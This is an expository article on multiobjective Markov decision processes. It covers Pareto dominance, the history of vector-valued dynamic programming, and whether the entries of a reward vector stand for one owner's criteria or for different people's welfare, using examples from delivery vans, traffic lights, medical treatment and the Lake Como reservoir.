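# Vector-valued rewards in Markov decision processes: objectives as criteria and objectives as people's welfare

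## Markov decision processes with a vector of rewards

A multiobjective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty in which each step yields a list of rewards instead of a single number. The rewards can measure different things one decision-maker cares about, such as speed, cost or safety. They can also measure how well different people fare under the same decisions. Researchers in operations research and artificial intelligence apply the model to reservoirs, medical treatment, wind farms and traffic, where improving one objective usually worsens another.

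### The model with a single reward

The multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which dates back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) describe the MDP in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. At each step the system is in some *state*, such as the water level of a lake or the position of a robot, and an agent picks an *action*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state, which is what "Markov" refers to. Each step also yields a *reward*, which is a number. The model also includes a probability distribution over starting states and a *discount factor* γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

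The *return* of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it comes at the first step and 8.1 if it comes at the third. When the process stops after a fixed number of steps (a *finite horizon*), modellers usually leave out the discount and add up the rewards.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy specifies one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives the probability of choosing each action. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every step. A history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier information, such as past states or rewards.

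The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each starting state, that is, the average over the runs that chance might produce. For a stationary deterministic policy that picks action a in state s, the Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The equation holds because the return is a sum, so its first term can be separated from the rest. Most standard planning and learning algorithms rely on this equation, and they lose that basis when the quantity to maximise is not additive. For finite, discounted MDPs with additive returns, some optimal policy is also stationary and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state.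 This guarantee does not fully carry over to rewards with several entries.

### From a number to a vector

A MOMDP keeps the states, actions, transitions and discount factor of an MDP and changes only the reward. Each step now yields a vector **r** with one entry per objective. The *value vector* of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of these vectors:

**V**(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + … | π]

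E is the expectation over all randomness, including the starting state and any randomness in the policy. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes the return of a single run from the value vector. The return is a random vector that differs from run to run. The value vector is the expectation of the return, and it is fixed for a given policy and starting distribution.

By convention, more is better in every entry, so a cost enters as a negative reward. Some quantities are best at an ideal level; the operations researcher Richard Soland gave temperature and sugar content as examples in 1979. Mifrani's *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, a guide to a software package for these models, describes Soland's remedy of replacing such a quantity with a score that falls as the quantity moves away from the ideal in either direction.

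Working out the value vector of a given policy is no harder in principle than working out an ordinary value, because each entry has its own Bellman equation and the entries do not interact. Mifrani (2026), in *Solution Methods for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives the calculation for a stationary deterministic policy. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and Rᵢ lists the i-th reward in each state, then the i-th entry of the value, for all starting states at once, is

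Vᵢ = (I − γP)⁻¹ Rᵢ

where I is the identity matrix. Two objectives mean doing this twice.

Choosing between policies is harder when their values are vectors. Ordinary values from the same starting state can always be compared, because either one is larger or they are equal. But if one policy has a higher value on the first entry of the vector and a lower value on the second, the numbers alone do not rank the two policies. Comparing vectors entry by entry therefore gives what mathematicians call a *partial* order, which ranks some pairs but not others.

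The part of the ranking that needs no further information is *Pareto dominance*. In the form that *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) gives it, policy π′ dominates policy π exactly when

Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every objective i, and Vⱼ(π′) > Vⱼ(π) for at least one objective j.

In words, π′ is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If neither policy dominates the other and their value vectors differ, the two are *incomparable*. Choosing between incomparable policies requires a statement of how the objectives trade off against each other, which the MOMDP does not contain.

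### One van, five plans, two readings

Suppose that a depot sends out a van once a day, under one of five plans. Each plan yields two rewards by the evening.

| Plan | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 3 |

This problem is a MOMDP with one state, the van standing ready in the morning, and five actions. Each day is a complete run of one step, so there is nothing to discount and the return is the day's reward vector. The policy "always use plan D" has the value vector (6, 3).

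The return and the value vector need separate names because randomising can make them differ. If the dispatcher tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between A and B, the return on any day is either (10, 0) or (0, 10), but the value vector is (5, 5).

Now compare the plans themselves. C has 4 in both entries and E has 3 in both, so C dominates E. D dominates E as well: the two tie on the second entry, and D is ahead on the first. Those are the only cases of dominance among the ten possible pairs. A has the highest first entry of all and the lowest second entry, and B is its mirror image, so neither dominates another plan or falls to one. Between C and D, D leads by two points on the first entry and C by one point on the second. Pareto dominance therefore removes E and has nothing more to offer. (This assumes that the dispatcher must settle on one plan. The coin toss between A and B, at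 (5, 5), dominates C, and a coin with a suitable bias towards A dominates D.)

On the *multicriteria reading*, the van belongs to one owner who wants fast deliveries and a low energy bill. The first entry of the reward vector measures speed and the second measures energy saving. Plan A is to drive the van as fast as possible, and plan B is to drive it as gently as possible. To choose between C and D, the owner has to decide whether two extra points of speed make up for losing one point of energy saving, and both the gain and the loss fall on the same person.

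On the *multiuser reading*, the van serves two villages, and each entry measures the service that one of them receives. Under plan A, the first village gets excellent service and the second gets none. Choosing between C and D now means deciding whether two extra points for the first village justify taking one from the second. The gain and the loss fall on different people. Plan E remains a poor choice because C would leave both villages better off.

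Whoever builds the model decides what each entry of the reward vector means. The state, actions, table of rewards, value vectors and dominance relations are identical whether the entries stand for an owner's two wishes or for two villages, so a reader cannot tell from the numbers which description is right. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both cases with the phrase "all users (or objectives)" in its definition of a welfare function, a rule that turns the vector into one number for a whole group.

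In real problems, it can be hard to tell whether the objectives are criteria or people's welfare. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a lake whose operator controls the dam gates. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water over winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the level to stay within a range that avoids floods. The operator could treat irrigation shortfall and flood risk either as two criteria for running the lake well or as measures of the interests of the farmers and the people on the shore.

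### Where the model came from

Vector payoffs entered the theory of repeated decisions through games. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, considered two players who repeatedly play a game that pays out a vector each round. Katz, in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, asks whether the first player can force the average payoff to approach a set of points fixed in advance. Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, explain Blackwell's method as a way of steering the running average. Whenever the average lies outside the target set, the player finds the direction of the nearest point in the set and plays the next round to push the average that way. Blackwell's game has an opponent and no changing state, so it is not yet an MDP, but it already has a reward that is kept as a vector and a strategy that must depend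 on past payoffs.

The earliest vector-valued result for models with changing states seems to be that of Brown and Strauch, who in 1965 extended the principle behind Bellman's equation to a broad class of abstract returns over finite horizons. The subject then developed within operations research. Hartley wrote a technical report on finite discounted vector MDPs at Manchester in 1979. In 1980, Furukawa treated processes with countably many states in a chapter of a volume edited by Hartley, Thomas and White. The textbook chapter *Non-Standard Criteria* traces the formalism to Furukawa and White. The work also had a practical motive, since according to Mifrani's introduction, a survey for the operations research journal *Interfaces* found that the multi-objective nature of real problems was one of the main obstacles to using MDPs.

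The most influential paper of the period was White (1982), *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes*. White wanted a vector version of Bellman's equation. With a single reward, each state has one best value, and the equation works backwards from the last step to find it. With a vector, each state has a whole set of undominated value vectors, so White's equation computes sets:

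Uₜ(s) = eff ⋃ₐ { **R**ₜ(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Uₜ₊₁(s′) }

For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward to every possible weighted combination of undominated vectors from the next states. It pools the results over all actions, and "eff" then removes every vector dominated by another in the pool.

The equation became a standard reference, and for four decades nobody published a refutation of the claim that it yields exactly the undominated value vectors. Mifrani (2023) showed in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* that the claim is false under White's own assumptions. The counterexample has two states, two actions in each, two rewards, and three decisions followed by a final reward. White allowed only *Markovian* policies, whose rule may change over time but cannot depend on past states. The example has 64 deterministic Markovian policies. A complete search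 from one starting state found six undominated value vectors, but White's equation gives thirteen, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the 64 policies attains.

The error comes from mixing continuations. Suppose that chance leads from today's state to either s₁ or s₂ tomorrow. The equation allows any undominated continuation from s₁ to be paired with any undominated continuation from s₂. If both continuations later pass through the same state and call for different actions there, an agent can carry out the combination only by remembering which way chance went. This conflict never arises with a single reward, because the same continuation from a given state is best whatever happened before. Mifrani proved that White's equation is correct if policies may depend on the states already visited. It is also correct without memory if the transitions are deterministic, or if there are at most two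 decisions before the final reward. Memory can therefore enlarge the set of undominated outcomes in a MOMDP, although an ordinary MDP doesn't need it. Hayes and colleagues credit White's paper with the observation that policies may benefit from using information beyond the current state, such as the sum of the rewards so far.

In *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming*, Henig (1983) showed that under certain monotonicity conditions, which MDPs meet, at least one undominated policy is stationary. Every undominated return also lies in the convex hull of the returns of stationary policies, so it is a weighted average of those returns.

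All of this work was for a decision-maker who knows the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent does not need to know them, because it learns a policy by trial and error. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, brought vector rewards into this field with a version of an old philosophical puzzle, Leibniz's ass. A hungry donkey stands midway between two plates of food. If it goes to one, a thief may empty the other, so a donkey that won't risk losing either plate will stay put and starve. At each step, the reward vector records whether the donkey eats and whether a plate is stolen.

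Gábor and colleagues ranked policies first by how much the donkey eats, counting food only up to the amount that keeps it alive, and broke ties by how few plates disappear. A ranking that uses the second entry only to break ties on the first is called *lexicographic*. It compares every pair of policies, so the order is no longer partial and it again makes sense to speak of a single best policy. Under suitable conditions, the Bellman optimality equation and the usual learning algorithms still apply. Gábor and colleagues noted that without a natural weighting of the entries, one would have to fall back on Pareto optimality.

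Six years later, Mannor and Shimkin knew of no other work on reinforcement learning with several objectives. Their algorithms were based on Blackwell's work. The agent learns to steer its long-run average reward vector into a target set, in an unfamiliar environment that an adversary may disturb. Their example is a greenhouse in which the acceptable humidity depends on the temperature.

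## What an objective can stand for

In the van example, the same numbers could represent either one owner with two wishes or two villages sharing a service. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) defines these two readings of a reward vector. On the multicriteria reading, each entry is a criterion to optimise, such as quality of service, power consumption or monetary gain. On the multiuser reading, each entry is the welfare of one user or stakeholder, meaning anyone the decisions affect. Weng's examples of the multiuser reading are the average waiting time of cars in each lane at a traffic light and the quality of service for each user of a data centre.

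Quality of service can stand for either a criterion or a person's welfare. One figure for the whole data centre is a criterion, while a separate figure for each user measures that user's welfare. The difference therefore depends on whose gain or loss is measured, not on the kind of quantity.

According to Weng, in most work on multiobjective optimisation the objectives are criteria. Weng chose to treat them as the welfare of different users because this raises questions of fairness. Christian Shelton had earlier paired multiple goals with multiple users in reinforcement learning.

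### Probabilities and unknown rewards

*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) distinguishes three interpretations of objectives. Objectives can be criteria by which one agent evaluates its actions, such as the duration, cost and length of a route. When the effects of actions are uncertain, an objective can be a probability of success or a measure of risk. When there are several agents, each objective can be the payoff of a different one. A single problem may combine all three.

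A standard reward vector can include the probability of an event as an objective. If one entry gives a reward of 1 when the van arrives by noon and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted expected return is the probability of arriving by noon. An owner who cares about that probability is one person with several criteria, so the objective counts as a criterion unless the risk falls on somebody else.

Weng's 2017 paper also added a fourth source of reward vectors, in which nobody needs to have several objectives at all. Sometimes there is one reward function but nobody knows its values. Suppose that a doctor can grade each step of a treatment as bad, fair or good, but cannot say how much better one grade is than another. Call the unknown values x₁ < x₂ < x₃. If a policy leads on average to n₁ bad, n₂ fair and n₃ good steps, its value is

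n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + n₃x₃ = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)x₁ + (n₂ + n₃)(x₂ − x₁) + n₃(x₃ − x₂)

The right-hand side replaces the counts with running totals of all steps, steps graded fair or better, and steps graded good. The gaps x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂ are positive, and every policy has the same total number of steps, so a policy that dominates another on the running totals is better whatever values the grades have.

Over three steps, a policy with three fair steps has totals (3, 3, 0), and one with a step of each grade has (3, 2, 1). Neither dominates, because the ranking depends on whether the gap between good and fair is larger than the gap between fair and bad. A policy with two fair steps and one good step has (3, 3, 1) and beats both. The vector is used here because a single reward function is not fully known, and its "objectives" don't stand for separate wishes or separate people.

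This changes what a rule for choosing among vectors means. One common rule measures how far a policy falls short of the best attainable value on each entry, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Weng proved that, in this construction, the rule also minimises worst-case regret, the most that a policy could lose against the best alternative over all possible values of the grades. The rule therefore guards against a wrong guess about those values. If the entries instead measured the welfare of two villages, the same rule would protect whichever village was furthest from its own best outcome.

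### Tests for telling the readings apart

Five questions about the situation that a model describes help to show which reading applies.

A van's owner may weigh speed against energy saving however they like, because they bear both the gain and the loss. When the objectives are the welfare of two villages, neither village has the right to set the trade-off for both. Hayes and colleagues warn that engineers who write a single reward take over decisions that belong to someone else, such as a government in the case of a reservoir. Even the right decision-maker needs a mandate to trade one person's welfare against another's.

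Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example from electricity grids in *Welfarist Control Design*. Households with solar panels sometimes produce more power than the grid can take, and the operator must limit some households' output. Minimizing the total cut suits laws that call for maximum renewable generation, while minimizing the largest cut to any one household suits rules on non-discriminatory access to the network. An engineer who programs one of these policies has therefore chosen between public mandates. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several human teachers with different preferences, treats whether combining those preferences is legitimate as a normative question and leaves it to future work.

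One way to tell whether entries represent people's welfare or criteria is to check whether swapping two of them should matter. If the entries represent villages with equal standing, plan A at (10, 0) and plan B at (0, 10) are equally good, since they differ only in which village gets the service. Hall and colleagues call this requirement *anonymity*: if two people exchange their costs, the social ranking stays the same. If the entries are criteria such as speed and energy saving, an owner has no reason to be indifferent between ten points of one and ten points of the other. Entries can fail this test and still represent people's welfare, because, as Hall and colleagues point out, anonymity may be inappropriate when some people have a predetermined priority. For example, an ambulance and a delivery van are not interchangeable at a junction, but their entries still concern different people.

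When the entries are the welfare of two villages, moving three points from the first to the second turns (10, 0) into (7, 3). Many theories of fairness count that as an improvement because the worse-off village gains what the better-off one loses. When the entries are speed and energy saving, the same change trades three points of speed for three points of energy saving, and whether it helps depends on the owner's preferences.

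An agent can be trained to balance objectives that do not represent people. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in a simulated building of four rooms with three goal locations, each with its own entry in the reward vector. When the agent maximised the sum of the returns, it favoured the nearest goal. When it maximised *Nash social welfare*, here the sum of the logarithms of the returns, it visited the goals about equally. A fairness index that equals 1 when all entries are equal rose from 0.500 to 0.996, while the total return fell only from 0.086 to 0.082. The index here measures balance between locations, and whether that balance has any value depends on what the locations stand for.

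When the objectives are one owner's criteria, the owner can look at the undominated policies and choose one. When the objectives are the welfare of different people, such as villages sharing a service, whoever chooses is also deciding for the others. Weng adds that an autonomous system often has nobody available to choose, because it must apply one policy automatically.

Some researchers don't specify whether objectives are one person's criteria or different people's welfare. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that produces many fair policies and lets end users select one according to their preferences. If the objectives are one user's criteria, that user is choosing a trade-off among their own criteria. If they are the welfare of different users, the person who selects the policy also decides how everybody else fares. *Navigating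 the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) assigns one reward function to each stakeholder, but the stakeholders may be demographic groups in a democracy, parties with an interest in a company, or abstract differences in values.

**Can an entry be deliberately misreported?** Suppose the villages score the five plans, and the dispatcher picks the plan whose lower score is highest. With honest scores, that is plan C, at (4, 4). If the first village falsely scores plan C as 2, the dispatcher switches to plan D, at (6, 3), and that village gets six points of service instead of four. An energy meter can also be wrong, but its errors are not attempts to change the plan. In *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that deals with this problem, researchers look for payments that remove the incentive to lie. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) notes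 that such schemes typically need near-optimal policies and exact statements of everyone's preferences, both of which are hard to get in complex sequential problems.

People can also differ in their beliefs, which the standard model cannot represent. A MOMDP has one transition function for all entries of the reward vector, but one village may expect the road to flood while the other does not. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers a single agent that serves several people with different beliefs. These differences are likely to matter when the people negotiate over what the agent should do.

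A MOMDP also normally has one discount factor. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), each person has their own. A reward of 10 at the third step is worth 8.1 to somebody with γ = 0.9 but 2.5 to somebody with γ = 0.5. If the aim is to maximise the total payoff, a modeller can merge everyone who has the same discount factor into one player by adding up their rewards. Maximising the total payoff of equally patient people is therefore mathematically the same as maximising the sum of one person's equally weighted criteria.

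### A treatment, a traffic light and a reservoir

Choosing a drug with side effects is the clearest multicriteria case. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) surveys work on schizophrenia that used data from an 18-month study of antipsychotic drugs. One group gave each treatment three rewards, for symptom reduction, side effects and quality of life. Their first method assumed that a patient's trade-off among the three was linear and fixed. Later methods computed policies for all preferences at once, or recommended a set of treatments at each decision.

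The patient bears all three consequences, so the patient can decide how to trade them off and choose a treatment from the set. It makes no sense to treat relief from hallucinations and freedom from weight gain as interchangeable, or to call a transfer between them "fair". A patient who misstates their preferences mostly risks getting a treatment they like less.

The trade-off may still change over time. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026), patients answer a questionnaire at each stage of treatment. Their answers determine a weight w between 0 and 1, and the method maximises w times one outcome plus (1 − w) times another. A patient with w = 0.75 cares three times as much about the first outcome as about the second. Each patient has their own w, but the method never trades one patient's gain against another's loss, so having many patients does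 not by itself make this a multiuser problem.

A decision problem becomes multiuser when it involves more than one person's preferences. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* models the preferences of patients and healthcare providers, which may conflict. A hospital that must divide its attention between demographic groups also has a multiuser problem, even if health is the only outcome it measures.

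At a traffic light with one entry per lane, the answers are nearly the reverse. No driver may set the trade-off for the junction, and the drivers change from minute to minute, so there is no one to offer a menu to. Swapping entries makes sense if the lanes carry similar traffic, because 60 seconds of waiting in one lane and 20 in another is then as good or bad as the opposite. If one lane holds forty cars and another holds one, treating the lanes equally means treating the drivers unequally. Shifting some waiting from the slowest lane to the fastest is a natural idea of fairness, and Weng tested it on a simulated junction with eight lanes. Sensors measure the waiting, so the drivers have nothing to misreport, which shows that entries can concern people's welfare even when nobody can manipulate them.

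An objective that starts as a criterion can come to stand for a group's welfare as designers revise the model. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city and treats air pollution as one objective. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school. The designers then split the objective into overall pollution and pollution near sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. Both objectives measure pollution, but the second tracks the exposure of particular people.

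The reservoir is the hardest case. Yang, Giuliani and Castelletti (2023), in *Operationalizing equity in multipurpose water systems*, studied Lake Como in northern Italy, whose operator has traditionally balanced flood control against irrigation. They used four objectives:

- the share of days on which the lake stays below flood level,
- the average share of irrigation demand that the operator meets,
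- the share of days on which the lake is high enough for recreation, and
- the share of days on which the river's flow is close to natural.

Three of these criteria represent the interests of farmers, people in flood-prone Como and the tourist trade, and Yang and colleagues describe the objectives as capturing stakeholders' competing interests. They added an equity index, the standard deviation of the four scores divided by their mean. Applying such an index to the speed and energy use of one owner's van would be odd. In the Lake Como simulations, adding the index to the two traditional objectives indirectly improved results for recreation and the river, neither of which the lake's current operation explicitly considers.

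The swap test shows why the multiuser reading fits only in part. All four scores run from 0 to 1, but they are not interchangeable. In an example from Yang and colleagues, flood reliability can range from 0.7 to 1.0 and the river score from 0.6 to 0.9, so a score of 0.85 is halfway up the range for floods but five-sixths of the way up for the river. They therefore also converted the scores into levels of satisfaction before comparing them, and found that the choice of conversion strongly affected the results. The conversions were hypothetical, and the researchers stressed the need to learn what actual stakeholders and policymakers prefer.

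Gauges can record the lake's level, but only the farmers can report how much a dry week hurts them, so they can misreport it. Hayes and colleagues propose computing a set of policies and leaving the choice to a collective decision by a local council or government, whose members would be choosing on behalf of others. The river's ecosystem is a further complication, because no human user represents it and its entry need not correspond to any one person's welfare.

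### "Objectives are not agents"

Some researchers solve a single decision-maker's problem by turning each objective into a player in a game or a voter in an election, and then adopting the policy on which these imaginary agents settle. Hayes and colleagues object that "objectives are not agents". Their argument has four premises:

1. A good solution to a multiobjective problem is one with high utility for the user.
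2. A user may care more about some objectives than others, and the objectives may interact in non-linear ways.
3. Voting rules and Nash equilibria are tools for finding compromises between agents who each have their own utility, and they cannot capture the way one user's objectives combine.
4. A Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own choice, can be Pareto-dominated.

They conclude that a vote or an equilibrium among objectives offers no guarantee of a trade-off that the user wants.

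Suppose the van's owner also cares about safety, and that speed, energy saving and safety get one vote each. A plan that is slightly faster and uses slightly less energy than another, but is far more dangerous, wins by two votes to one. Extra votes for safety could correct the result, but the owner would have to say how many, and after that the vote adds little. Even a weighted vote could miss an interaction between objectives. For example, the owner might stop caring about energy once deliveries become too slow to keep customers.

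The premise about equilibria is sound too. In the prisoner's dilemma example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two players get a total payoff of 2 at equilibrium but would get 6 if they cooperated. If the two players were one owner's criteria, both criteria would score lower than they could, and the owner would bear both losses. But this premise doesn't count against voting in general, because a voting rule that respects unanimity never picks a plan that every voter ranks below another available plan.

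The argument also depends on the purpose of the model. Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation*, assigned a virtual agent to each of two objectives at Lake Como, flood prevention and irrigation. The agents negotiated a new operating policy from time to time, and each agent bargained more or less rigidly depending on recent performance on its objective. Over 50 simulated years, the negotiations reproduced the recorded water releases well, including changes in the operator's attitude to risk after very wet or very dry spells. The objection does not apply to this model because Mason and colleagues wanted to explain what the operator had done, while the first premise concerns what would serve a user best.

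Hayes and colleagues allow one exception. An altruistic agent cares about the agents around it, so their utilities can be objectives for that agent. The agent may be more or less altruistic, and it can require that the outcome be fair to the others.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Weng and Hayes and colleagues arises because they discuss opposite translations. Hayes and colleagues object to turning one person's criteria into imaginary people, whereas Weng represents real people's welfare as entries of a vector, to which one controller applies one function. The lanes in Weng's traffic problem don't vote or play a game, so the argument about votes and equilibria doesn't apply to it.

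The sources conflict on whether one entry of the reward vector can stand for one person. Hayes and colleagues say that objectives do not typically correspond to the interests of single agents, because each agent cares about several objectives, whereas Weng gives every user exactly one entry. A driver at a red light cares about fuel and safety as well as waiting time, so average waiting time is at best part of the driver's welfare. Weng's formulation can accommodate this if the entry combines everything that matters to the driver, but then somebody has to construct that entry.

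They also differ on why other people's welfare should count. For Hayes and colleagues, the user's utility is the final standard, and the welfare of others matters because an altruistic agent cares about it. An agent that cared less could give it less weight. Weng requires the function to treat people equally, whatever the controller's owner prefers. Weng's position suits public systems better, because drivers have a claim to fair treatment at a junction even if the engineers who program the lights feel no altruism towards them. Hayes and colleagues come close to accepting this when they list fair outcomes for several participants among the things a single reward may be unable to express.

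### Who acts and who is affected

The word "agent" adds to the confusion because it can mean a decision-maker or someone with interests at stake. The drivers at a junction have interests, but the controller decides when the lights change. Rădulescu and colleagues study problems in which several agents act, each on behalf of one or more users, and classify these problems in two ways.

The first division concerns rewards. Under a *team reward*, all agents receive the same vector, while under *individual rewards* their vectors may differ. The second division concerns utility. The agents may share one utility function (*team utility*), each may have its own (*individual utility*), or a designer may seek the best outcome for everybody according to a social welfare function (*social choice*). The table gives an example of each combination.

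| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | A company whose agents all serve the same interest | Players on a shared quest in an online game, who value its rewards differently | A government that weighs traffic delays against the cost of road maintenance |
| **Individual rewards** | Not realistic | Commuters who choose between a taxi and a train | An auction in which fair payments matter as well as the winning bid |

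Rădulescu and colleagues dismiss the combination of individual rewards and team utility because agents with the same preferences still get different utilities if they receive different reward vectors.

People can disagree even when they all get the same outcome. In one example, a group of friends, each represented by a software agent, is choosing a holiday. They agree on four objectives: low cost, a short distance to the beach, many hours of sun and many museums nearby. Every friend gets the same hotel and so the same reward vector, but one may care most about the beach and another about the museums. The entries of the vector are criteria, and the conflict between the friends lies in their utility functions, so counting the entries would not reveal it.

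In the taxi and train example, the vectors also differ. A taxi ride costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, while the train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. If both commuters take the taxi, they split the fare and pay 10 each. One commuter's cost depends on the other's choice, and each weighs money against time in their own way. Planners of such systems have to consider whether an agreement is *stable*, meaning nobody has an incentive to break it.

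The multiuser reading is a special case of this scheme, with as many objectives as agents and each agent's utility equal to its own entry in the vector. It resembles an ordinary game with one payoff per player, except that, according to Rădulescu and colleagues, all the agents receive the whole vector and can care about each other's entries. For example, they can agree never to adopt a Pareto-dominated policy, so that each agent helps the others whenever doing so doesn't reduce its own entry.

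A multiuser MOMDP is simpler, because only one agent acts. Weng's traffic light affects drivers in eight lanes, but no driver has to cooperate for the chosen policy to take effect. If drivers switched to other streets in response to the lights, the lanes' waiting times would depend on the drivers' decisions as well as the controller's, and the engineers would need to model the situation as a game to predict them. Hall and colleagues similarly distinguish a planner with the authority to control a system from a designer who sets rules to which people respond strategically.

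### People with several criteria each

If each person cares about several things, a reward vector with one entry per person or one entry per criterion can have too few entries. Suppose the van now carries flour and firewood to the two villages, each village needs both to bake bread, and there are two plans.

| | Village 1: flour, firewood | Village 2: flour, firewood | Total: flour, firewood |
|---|---|---|---|
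| **Plan P** | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) |
| **Plan Q** | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (10, 10) |

A model with one entry per criterion assigns (10, 10) to both plans, so it doesn't distinguish them. The villages' totals don't either, because each village gets ten units under either plan. But a village can bake only as much bread as its scarcer supply allows, so its utility is the lower of its two entries. Each village therefore has a utility of 0 under plan P and 5 under plan Q.

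The totals can also hide a difference in the other direction. If village 1 wants only flour and village 2 wants only firewood, plan P gives each village a utility of 10 and plan Q gives each 5. The better plan depends on how people value their own bundles, and adding across people first loses that information.

A model that avoids the problem keeps four entries, one for each combination of village and criterion, and combines them in two stages. If **x**₁ and **x**₂ are the villages' bundles, each village's own utility function turns its bundle into a number, and a welfare function W then combines the two numbers:

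W(u₁(**x**₁), u₂(**x**₂))

The functions u₁ and u₂ express trade-offs within one village's interests, while W expresses trade-offs between villages. Hall and colleagues likewise recommend that the designer first evaluate how well off each person is under an outcome, and then base the decision for the whole system on those evaluations. In the scheme of Rădulescu and colleagues, this combines individual rewards with social choice, although here one van driver carries out the plan.

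There is a special case in which the order makes no difference. If both villages use the same linear weights **w** and W simply adds up their utilities, then

**w** · **x**₁ + **w** · **x**₂ = **w** · (**x**₁ + **x**₂)

and the totals per criterion are enough. This fails in general when the villages have different weights, when a utility is non-linear, as in the bread example, or when W gives extra weight to the worse-off village.

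The Lake Como problem could also need the longer vector. A farmer who lives on the shore can lose a harvest to drought and have a cellar flood. The irrigation and flood control scores are averages over the whole system, so they would be the same whether those losses fell on the same households or on different ones.

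## Utility functions and the policies worth keeping

When the entries of the reward vector are one owner's criteria, the best policy depends on the owner's preferences, which the people computing the policies often know little about. One response is to define the Pareto front as the solution, compute it and hand it over. Roijers and colleagues call this the *axiomatic approach* and argue for a *utility-based approach* instead. Somebody has to choose a policy before it runs, and that choice uses the owner's utility function, at least implicitly, to turn each value vector into a single number. Which policies are worth computing depends on what the modeller knows about that function and which kinds of policy the owner will accept.

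Hayes and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. The modeller gathers any available information about the user's utility and decides which types of policy to allow. These determine the set of policies to look for. The modeller then picks an algorithm that finds such a set and, if the set has several members, designs a way for the user to choose among them. The Pareto front may still be the right set, but the modeller then has a reason for computing it.

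### Undominated sets and coverage sets

Suppose the modeller knows only that the owner's utility function u belongs to some family of functions. The *undominated set* contains every policy that is best for at least one function in the family:

U(Π) = { π : for some u in the family, u(**V**(π)) ≥ u(**V**(π′)) for every policy π′ }

Some of these policies may be redundant, for example because two have the same value vector. A *coverage set* is any subset of the undominated set that contains a best policy for every u in the family. The undominated set is unique, but a problem can have several coverage sets, and a smaller one saves work.

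If the modeller knows only that u is *monotonically increasing*, so that raising one entry without lowering another never reduces utility, the policies to keep are those on the Pareto front. A *Pareto coverage set* keeps one policy for each value vector on the front. If the modeller also knows that u is linear, it has the form

u(**V**) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

with positive weights that add up to 1. A coverage set for this family is a *convex coverage set* (CCS). Linear utility suits goods that have a market price. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine, where each entry is the expected number of kilos of one mineral and the weights are the day's prices.

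### Weighted sums and distance from an ideal

The van example shows how much the choice of family of utility functions matters. The table gives each plan's weighted sum for three weights on the first entry, and its largest shortfall from the reference point (10, 10).

| Plan | Value vector | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
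| B | (0, 10) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 10 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6 |
| D | (6, 3) | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 7 |
| E | (3, 3) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7 |

No choice of weights makes C, D or E the best plan. For any weight w on the first entry, A or B scores at least 5, while C always scores 4 and E always scores 3. Plan D scores 3 + 3w, which beats A only if w is below 3/7 and beats B only if w is above 7/13, and no w satisfies both conditions. The CCS is therefore {A, B}, although the Pareto front of the five plans is {A, B, C, D}.

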